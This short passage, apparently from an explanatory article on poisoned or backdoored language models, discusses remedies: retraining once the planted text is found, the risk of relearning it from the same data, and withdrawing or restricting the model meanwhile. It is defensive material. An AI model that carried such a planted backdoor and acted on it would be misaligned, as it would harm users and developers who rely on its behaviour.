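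Full retraining is still the most thorough remedy if the developer can identify the planted text. Otherwise, the new model may learn it again from the same dataset. In the meantime, the developer can withdraw the model or limit what it can do, as Hu and colleagues recommend for agents.
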